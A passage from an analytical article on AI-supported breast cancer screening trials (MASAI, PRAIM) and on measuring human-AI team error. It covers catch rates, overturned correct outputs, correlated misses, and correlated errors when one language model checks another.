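| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. According to the formula for sorting, sending cases to one reader instead of two can't increase detection if radiologists read as before, so they must have read differently. The marks may have drawn their attention to cancers they would have overlooked, or the high scores may have made them more willing to recall patients. Having fewer cases to read may also have left them less tired. The trial tested these changes together, so it can't separate their effects.

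Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose AI scores were in the top 1%. Any cancer among the other 400 would be a failure of judgement, because those cases carried the AI's strongest warning.

The benefit may have grown with practice. Among the first 80,000 women, screening found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, a gain of 20%. Among the remaining 26,000 or so, it found 94 with AI and 59 without, a gain of more than half. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and came to trust it. But chance could explain the difference between the two gains, and the earlier count was quick and preliminary.

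Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because finding extra cancers at screening matters most if they would otherwise have caused harm. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This result showed that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than the trial's 20% margin, but it did not show that it was better. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48).

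The sensitivity figures count only cancers diagnosed by the end of follow-up. By then doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have put about the same number in each. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 50 trials, so the control group probably still contained dozens of undiagnosed cancers. These would be found at the next screening round or later, or in some cases would never cause trouble. If the control group also had 420 cancers, the sensitivity of double reading was about 62%, not 73.8%. The 80.5% for AI-supported reading must also be too high, by an unknown amount, because it leaves out cancers that the AI and the radiologists both missed and that had not yet caused symptoms.

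MASAI also can't show how far the radiologists' misses overlapped with the AI's. The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's images, and radiologists in the AI group were not blind to its results, so neither group provides independent judgements from both. Even double reading was not independent, because second readers could see the first reader's assessment. An interval cancer in the AI group might be one that nobody could see, one that the AI scored low and a single reader then missed, or one that the AI marked and two readers dismissed. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms for reanalysis with newer algorithms. Running an AI on the control group's images would supply the missing comparison.

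### Cleared cases and a safety net in Germany

In the first 80,000 MASAI women, only six of the 244 cancers found with AI came from the 30,464 cases that scored 1 to 7. Clearing those cases without a reader would have saved about two thirds of the remaining readings. But the radiologists knew the scores were low, and may have found fewer cancers there as a result.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German PRAIM study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI tagged 57% of cases as normal and classed 1.5% as highly suspicious. Radiologists read every case, and a safety-net alert appeared when they called a highly suspicious one normal.

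The study was not randomised. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use the viewing software that displayed the AI's results, and some used it for cases the AI had tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest. The raw figures are 6.4 cancers detected and 44.5 recalls per thousand women with AI, and 6.0 and 38.4 without. After adjusting for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the case, Eisemann and colleagues estimated 6.7 cancers detected and 37.4 recalls with AI, and 5.7 and 38.3 without. The adjustment more than doubles the gain in cancers detected and removes the increase in recalls, so the study's conclusions depend on it. When the researchers replaced the AI with a placebo, they found almost no gain (0.8%) with the same analysis, which supports the adjustment.

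More than half of the estimated gain was DCIS, the early form of cancer that older CAD tools also tended to find. The increase in invasive cancers was 7.8%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In MASAI, by contrast, 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive.

The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. r(x) depends on how many of those women had cancer, which nobody will know until the follow-up is complete.

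To estimate the effect of clearing, Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the cases tagged as normal. The gain in cancers detected shrank only from 17.6% to 16.7%, recalls fell by 15%, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer cases to read. Compared with reading everything, clearing misses the cancers that the AI clears but a reader would have found, E[a·(1 − h)]. Unlike joint misses, these can be counted without waiting for interval cancers, and there were 20 in the AI group.

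That count may be too low, because radiologists spent less time on cases tagged "normal", a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for cases without a tag or alert. They found 0.13 cancers per thousand normal-tagged cases. In the control group, where the software did not show AI results during the reading, radiologists found 0.23 per thousand. At that rate, they would have found 36 cancers among the AI group's normal-tagged cases instead of 20. The difference is on the edge of statistical significance, and it may come from radiologists switching software when a case looked worrying. If the tag did cause the difference, radiologists missed about 16 cancers because of it, far fewer than the 204 found through the safety net.

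PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers. MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results when its final analysis appeared, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 paper by an expert panel, cites a non-randomised study in which AI support was associated with 17% more cancers found, 34% less reading and 32% fewer false alarms.

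### Cancers that both miss

Researchers can estimate joint misses by running an AI on old mammograms of women whose later diagnoses they know. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* did this for Norway's screening programme, comparing version 1.7 of an AI, which MASAI used, with the newer version 2.1. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one. The share of interval cancers that received this score was almost unchanged, at 45.0% and 44.5%.

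To turn these shares into miss rates, we need to know how many cancers are interval cancers. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a study of 249,402 mammograms from Southern Denmark, they made up 558 of 2,033 cancers, or 27.4%. If Norway had the same proportion, and any score below 10 counts as a miss, the figures are:

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
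|---|---|---|
| AI misses | 24.5% | 19.9% |
| Screening misses | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Both miss, if independent | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Both miss, estimated | 15.1% | 15.2% |

The newer version misses almost a fifth fewer cancers, but the share that both it and the human readers miss does not fall. If it gave a blind second opinion and its flags always led to recall, it would catch no more of the cancers the readers miss than the old version did. It might still be useful for sorting cases or replacing a reader, where it also matters whether it detects the cancers that people usually find.

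Joint misses are more than twice as common as independence predicts, much as they were with the CAD tool in the British trial. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the estimate treats every interval cancer as a miss. Many of these cancers were probably invisible or absent at screening, as in the Swiss review, so no AI could have marked them. But a top score does not guarantee that the AI has found the cancer. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the AI scored five breasts highly enough for recall but failed to locate four of the eight cancerous lesions in them, the same kind of error as the wrongly marked cancers of the CAD era.

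The same evaluation measured difficulty much as the City group did, by the share of human readers who missed each lesion. The AI failed to locate 13 lesions, 4% of the total. The median human miss rate for these lesions was 62.6%.

Studies of women who have already had breast cancer can give a more complete count of the cancers that both radiologists and AI miss on mammograms, because doctors often examine these women with ultrasound as well. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 South Korean women with a new cancer in the other breast. On the mammograms, the radiologists and the AI both found 205 of the cancers, only the AI found 66, only the radiologists found 38, and both missed 145. The radiologists missed 46.5% and the AI 40.3%, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed 18.7%. They both missed 31.9%, which gives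 a covariance of 13 percentage points. These women were under surveillance, not in routine screening, and the miss rates are high because many of the cancers were found only by ultrasound or another method.

### Cancers that only one of them misses

AI and radiologists do not find all the same cancers. The AI alone found 66 cancers in the South Korean study and 19 in the Stockholm study. A service that wants diversity among its readers needs to know what kinds of cancer these are.

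*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers had disagreed. The AI missed cancers with a median size of 9 mm, while the readers missed cancers with a median size of 21 mm. People might therefore be better at detecting small cancers and AI at detecting large ones with unclear edges, but 26 cancers selected for disagreement can't show how common either kind is.

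In MASAI, AI support increased detection of most types of cancer but not of invasive lobular cancer, which can be subtle on a mammogram. Screening found 31 lobular cancers with AI and 40 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A Spanish study also found fewer lobular cancers with AI. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI gives lobular cancers lower scores, but noted that an earlier retrospective study does not support this. If the AI did score them lower, sorting mammograms by score would send more of these cancers to a single reader, who would also find them hard to detect.

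The results for dense breasts are more favourable. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in MASAI, sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, a larger gain than the average of about seven points. This gain is useful because readers miss more cancers in dense breasts.

Developers can try to build in diversity, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested for CAD tools. Lång and colleagues report that Transpara's training data included visible cancers that radiologists had missed on earlier mammograms. That should help, but in Norway version 2.1 improved on version 1.7 only for cancers that readers were already finding.

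## Putting numbers on human-AI teams

Managers who have people check an AI's work, in breast screening or anywhere else, want to know how many errors will get through. A common estimate multiplies two numbers. If the AI errs at rate a, and people catch a share c of its errors, the team should fail at this rate:

a × (1 − c)

If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and people catch 90% of its errors, the team's calculated error rate is 0.2%. This figure can be wrong because the catch rate comes from an unsuitable measurement, and because the calculation leaves out the errors people add when they overturn correct output.

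### Where the catch rate comes from

The most convenient figure for c is how well people do the task on their own. In the British trial, readers without prompts recalled 75.3% of the cancers, and the tool missed 25.0%. From these figures, the formula predicts that reader and tool together will miss 6.2%, but they missed 24.2%. The next table corrects the calculation one step at a time.

| Catch rate used | Share of cancers missed |
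|---|---|
| Unaided readers, all cancers (75.3%) | 6.2% |
| Unaided readers, cancers the tool missed (42.9%) | 14.3% |
| Readers with prompts, cancers the tool missed (40.6%) | 14.8% |
| As above, plus cancers the tool marked and readers missed | 24.2% |

The rise from 6.2% to 14.3% comes from measuring c on the tool's actual misses, which were harder than average for readers too. Testing people on planted errors doesn't solve this problem, because those errors may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own.

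Seeing the prompts changed the catch rate only slightly in this trial, but the effect can be large. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers caught far fewer of the AI's misses once they saw its output. If the AI caused the whole drop, measuring c without showing readers the AI's output would have put the share of its misses that they also missed at 29% instead of 61%.

The catch rate also varies between classes of case. Suppose that an AI errs on 1% of routine cases and 20% of unusual ones, that a tenth of cases are unusual, and that people catch 90% of its errors on routine cases but only 30% on unusual ones. The AI's average error rate is 2.9% and the average catch rate across all cases is 84%, so the formula predicts a failure rate of 0.46%. The true rate is 1.49%, because most of the AI's errors are on the unusual cases, where people catch few of them. The difference is a covariance like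 the one between the difficulties of reader and tool:

P(AI error gets through) = A × (1 − C) − cov(a, c)

Here A and C are averages over all cases. The covariance is negative when people tend to catch a smaller share of the AI's errors on the cases where it errs more often.

In this example, the catch rate on the AI's errors is 49%. If the share of unusual cases doubles from 10% to 20%, the catch rate falls to 40% and the failure rate rises to 2.9%, even though the people and the AI each perform as before on both classes of case.

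### Errors that people add

Every wrong decision by the team is one on which the AI was either right or wrong:

team error = P(AI right, team wrong) + P(AI wrong, team wrong)

The AI's errors divide in the same way:

AI error = P(AI wrong, team right) + P(AI wrong, team wrong)

Subtracting one from the other removes the cases on which both are wrong:

team error − AI error = P(AI right, team wrong) − P(AI wrong, team right)

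A team beats its AI if it corrects more AI errors than it spoils correct AI answers. This rule holds for any task, however the AI influences people, because it only counts outcomes. In the British trial, cancers that the tool missed and readers recalled made up about 10% of the total, while cancers that the tool marked and readers missed made up about 9%. The readers' miss rate, 24.2%, was therefore almost the same as the tool's, although the two disagreed on nearly a fifth of the decisions.

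Let v be the share of correct AI outputs that people overturn. The full formula for the team is then:

team error = a × (1 − c) + (1 − a) × v

The team does better than the AI alone only if a × c is larger than (1 − a) × v. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong 2% of the time and people catch 90% of its errors. If they also overturn 1% of its correct outputs, the team's failure rate is about 1.2%, six times the 0.2% that the short formula gives. If they overturn 3%, the failure rate is 3.1%, and the AI would do better on its own. Even if they caught every AI error, the team would still fail 2.9% of the time because of the correct outputs they overturned.

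As the AI improves, people can overturn fewer of its correct answers before they make the result worse. If an AI is wrong once in a thousand cases, people who catch 90% of its errors must overturn fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers, or the team will do worse than the AI alone.

Povyakalo and colleagues used the same subtraction with the unaided reader as the baseline. A team meant to beat both the person and the AI has to pass both tests.

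A human-AI team has to be judged on both missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. In the British trial, the tool marked 82.5% of the healthy cases, all of which would have been recalled if every mark had led to a recall. Readers with prompts recalled about 18%. A calculation limited to missed cancers would suggest that the readers added almost nothing to the tool.

### The smallest useful data set

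To support a claim about a human-AI team, an investigator needs to know how often the AI is right. They also need to know how often people are wrong with and without the AI, both when it is right and when it is wrong. The next table gives these rates for the British trial, with all the cancers treated as one class and all the healthy cases as another.

| Cases | Share of the cancers or healthy cases | Errors by readers alone | Errors by readers with the tool |
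|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool marked | 75.0% | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancers the tool missed | 25.0% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Healthy cases the tool left unmarked | 17.5% | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Healthy cases the tool marked | 82.5% | 18.9% | 20.0% |

All the quantities in the formulas above can be calculated from these figures. The last column gives the catch rate (100% − 59.4% = 40.6%) and the overturn rate (12.4%) for cancers. The column for readers alone is needed to separate the AI's influence on readers from shared difficulty, and the split between the AI's right and wrong outputs is needed to forecast the effect of a better AI.

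A real application needs such a table for each class of case, and an estimate of how common each class is where people will use the system. Another reason to separate the classes, according to Alberdi and colleagues, is that an aid can lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, and an error may do more harm in one class than in another.

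The truth about each case must come from a source other than the AI and the people being tested. Otherwise, cases that both get wrong count as correct, as happened with the unknown cancers in the Stockholm trial. The investigator should also randomise whether people first see a case with or without the AI. Some people should judge cases twice without it, so that the investigator can learn how many decisions change by chance.

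### When only the averages are known

Suppliers usually publish an average for the AI, and there may be another for people working alone. Call these failure rates p and q. The AI and the person cannot both fail more often than either of them fails, and if p and q add up to more than 1, they must overlap by at least the excess:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

For the cancers in the British trial, p is 0.250 and q is 0.247, so the joint failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.247. It would be 0.062 if the failures were independent, and it was actually 0.143. Given only p and q, unaided readers could have recalled anywhere from 1% to 100% of the cancers the tool missed (the catch rate).

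Dividing the cases into classes narrows the possible range of the joint failure rate, because the bounds apply within each class. In Povyakalo and colleagues' data, unaided readers missed 9.9% of the easy cancers and 69.4% of the difficult ones. The breakdown of the tool's results by class omits four cancers that the tool marked correctly. If all four were difficult, the joint failure rate lies between 0.040 and 0.191. If all four were easy, it lies between 0.107 and 0.240. Assuming independence within each class gives estimates of 0.094 and 0.134, respectively, which are closer to the true rate of 0.143 than the 0.062 calculated from the overall averages.

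The improvement is larger than a buyer could expect, because Povyakalo and colleagues sorted the cancers by how many of the same readers had missed them, which no buyer could do in advance.

The bounds are least helpful when failures are rare. Suppose an AI fails on 2% of cases and people fail on 5%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.1% of cases, but the true figure could be 2%, twenty times as high.

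### Research on complementarity

Computer scientists and psychologists study the same question under the name complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a team as complementary if its average error is lower than that of either the person or the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had tested the person, the AI and the two together. On average, teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The team did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better alone, but outperformed the person by 0.46 where the person was better alone.

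The short formula can't account for the losses, since a × (1 − c) is never larger than a. In tasks with right and wrong answers, a team that does worse than its AI must have changed more of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Gains over unaided people are also less impressive than they look. The review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies found such gains because the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have improved by always following it.

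Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which two AIs were equally accurate, but one human-AI team's performance improved and the other's declined.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but these averages cannot test it. On the birds, the team's error rate was 17 percentage points lower than the AI's, so people corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. They may have corrected all 27 and changed 10 correct answers to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues ask future studies to report all three averages. That would help, but calculating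 the catch rate also requires the team's accuracy split by whether the AI was right.

In more than 95% of the systems in their review, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and the AI in advance. Those teams outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.22 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

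Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how the correlation between classifiers affects the gain from combining them. They had 145 people sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and ran five image-recognition networks on the same 4,800 pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two people, two networks, or one of each. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

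For two equally good classifiers, the accuracy of the combination rises with this quantity:

r = s × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Here s is the strength of each classifier's evidence relative to its noise, and ρ is the correlation between them. A perfect copy (ρ = 1) adds nothing. A partner with a correlation of 0.7 raises r by 8%, and one with a correlation of 0.4 raises it by 20%. If the person's strength is s₁ and the network's is s₂, the formula becomes:

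r² = (s₁² + s₂² − 2 × ρ × s₁ × s₂) / (1 − ρ²)

With the correlations above, a network needs only about 79% of a person's strength to be as useful a partner as a second person. This is the engineers' argument that a less accurate component can be worth having if it fails on different cases. But Steyvers and colleagues also found that a person paired with a network outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network were fairly similar in accuracy.

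No one in this experiment saw the network's answers, so the result applies to a blind second reader whose opinion a computer combines with the first reader's. It does not show how advice changes a person's judgement.

According to a later theoretical preprint, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), no method that combines answers by confidence can beat the better partner once the correlation between the partners' errors reaches a certain threshold. This does not seem to rule out assigning whole classes of cases to whichever partner handles them better.

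Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who has to estimate a quantity and does not know how good the AI is. If the person knew exactly how the AI's estimates related to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed gain requires:

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error)

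Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ is the highest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. If half the variance in the person's estimates is error, the guarantee holds only when γ is below half of δ. For an expert whose estimates contain only 10% error, γ must be below a tenth of δ. The more accurate the person, the less their errors can covary with the AI's before the guarantee fails.

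Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Asking a model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

People may also use the advice badly. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. They concluded that, unless these mistakes could be corrected, it would be best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. The working paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls the second mistake correlation neglect. It separates the effect of AI advice into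 the new information the advice contains and the distortion in how people use it, much as comparing readers with and without prompts separates shared difficulty from the influence of the prompts.

These researchers seem to have reached the engineers' main results on their own. Steyvers and colleagues cite work on combining machine classifiers, including a 1996 paper by Tumer and Ghosh on correlated errors, but not Eckhardt and Lee, Littlewood and Miller, or the City group. Vaccaro and colleagues don't cite them either, and Byun and Wilder don't mention them in their review of related work. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a 2022 theory that is particularly close to the engineers' work, because it gives the person, the algorithm and the team separate loss rates for each type of case. The two fields arrived at the same quantity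 by different routes, which is some reason to trust it, though both rely on the same elementary probability.

### When the checker is also an AI

Developers often have one language model check another, assuming that a different model will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on published answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

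This measures something slightly different from joint failure. If a second model answers the same question and any disagreement goes to a person, an error gets through unnoticed at this rate:

P(both wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If they failed independently and picked wrong answers at random, they would give the same wrong answer on 1.3% of all questions, and nobody would notice these errors. If they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, the rate would be 2.4%. If they also tended to fail on the same questions, so that both were wrong on 12% instead of 4%, the rate would be 7.2%.

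Choosing a model from another company only slightly reduces shared errors. In the 71-model set, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, and pairs of accurate models agreed on errors most often. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the pattern, since accurate models would then agree on correct answers that were marked wrong.

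The overlap also distorts evaluation. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers. This overrated models less accurate than the reference model, because shared errors counted as correct, and underrated more accurate ones, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the reference model had erred. A data set built with an AI judge will therefore tend to overstate the catch rate of any checker that resembles the judge.

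Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers. That is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The majority vote is more informative, because 15 models with similar accuracy and independent errors would almost never produce a wrong majority.

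### Too many numbers and too few failures

Describing a team takes ten numbers for each class of case, because each of the two kinds of error has one error rate for the AI and four for people. Four classes would take 40 numbers, plus the case mix. Grouping cases into classes, as Strigini and colleagues did, keeps the count down, but 40 is still a lot for a hospital to measure.

Many decisions need fewer. The overturn rate is cheap to measure because most of an AI's outputs are correct, and it can settle the matter alone. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and people overturn 3% of its correct answers, the team does worse than the AI whatever the catch rate. Someone who knows a and v but not c can also state a safe upper limit, by assuming that people catch nothing:

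team error ≤ a + (1 − a) × v

For the cancers in the British trial, this gives a limit of 34%, well above the actual 24.2%. The limit is pessimistic, but unlike the 6.2% from the short formula, it can't lead a buyer to think a system is safer than it is.

The share of AI errors that people catch is harder to estimate when the AI rarely fails. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within ten points either way takes about 96 AI errors. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time makes that many in 4,800 cases, for one class and one kind of error. If the AI is wrong once in 10,000 cases, it takes nearly a million. A small sample of errors can also give false reassurance, because people who catch all 30 errors in a test could still have a true catch rate as low as about 90%.

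An investigator can collect errors faster by running the AI on old cases with known outcomes and showing people the ones it got wrong. But errors are then far more common than in normal work, and people may look harder for them. Evans and colleagues avoided this by hiding their test cases in a hospital's normal workload, but that is slow, and someone has to make sure that no real patient's care depends on the planted cases. Where errors are too rare even for that, the figure to report for the AI errors that get through is the upper bound, a, which assumes that the people checking catch none of them.

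Some classes may also be unknown in advance, but an analyst can at least report the share u of cases that fit none of the measured classes. The team's failure rate then lies between the known classes' total contribution to it and that total plus u. If u is 5%, the range is five percentage points wide, which is often larger than any benefit from the AI.

Confidence offers another way around the problem, because it can be used to sort cases without defining classes first. On the most distorted pictures, Steyvers and colleagues' model was right 63.6% of the time when it combined only the person's and the network's answers, and 74.8% of the time when it also used the person's confidence, the network's scores and the categories that each tended to confuse. The method works only to the extent that confidence follows accuracy, so it would fail if an AI were confidently wrong about a new kind of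 case.

### People and models that change

The most serious objection is that a and c may not stay constant long enough to be useful. Strigini and colleagues replied that partial knowledge is better than none, since an analyst can put the range of changes seen in similar tasks into the equations and see how uncertain the result is.

Earlier sections supply such a range. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and readers gain 1.6 points of sensitivity on those it marks, as in the British trial. The loss on the cancers the AI misses was 2.3 points in that trial, 7.3 points in Taplin's American study and 32 points in Taib's study, where it may be exaggerated. Overall sensitivity then rises by 1.2 points, rises by 0.7 points or falls by 1.8 points, respectively. The calculation shows that the most important measurement is how readers do on the cancers the AI misses. But a hospital can't use it to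 decide whether to buy the system, since the range includes both benefit and harm.

The reply is weaker still when one number depends on another. An analyst who enters a lower error rate for a new AI but keeps the same catch rate assumes that people will stay as vigilant. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5% but the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, just as many errors get through.

The catch rate can fall even if the human readers do not change. Norway compared two versions of a screening AI. By the estimates in the previous section, the newer version missed 19.9% of cancers instead of 24.5%, but the share missed by both the AI and the readers stayed at about 15%. Readers therefore caught 38% of the old version's misses but only 24% of the new version's. With the old catch rate, the formula predicts that the new version and the readers would both miss 12.3% of cancers, instead of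 the estimated 15.2%. These figures treat every interval cancer as a miss, so the miss rates are too high, but a falling catch rate is what one would expect if developers first fix the errors that people would have caught anyway. A buyer therefore has to measure the catch rate again for each new version, using that version's own errors.
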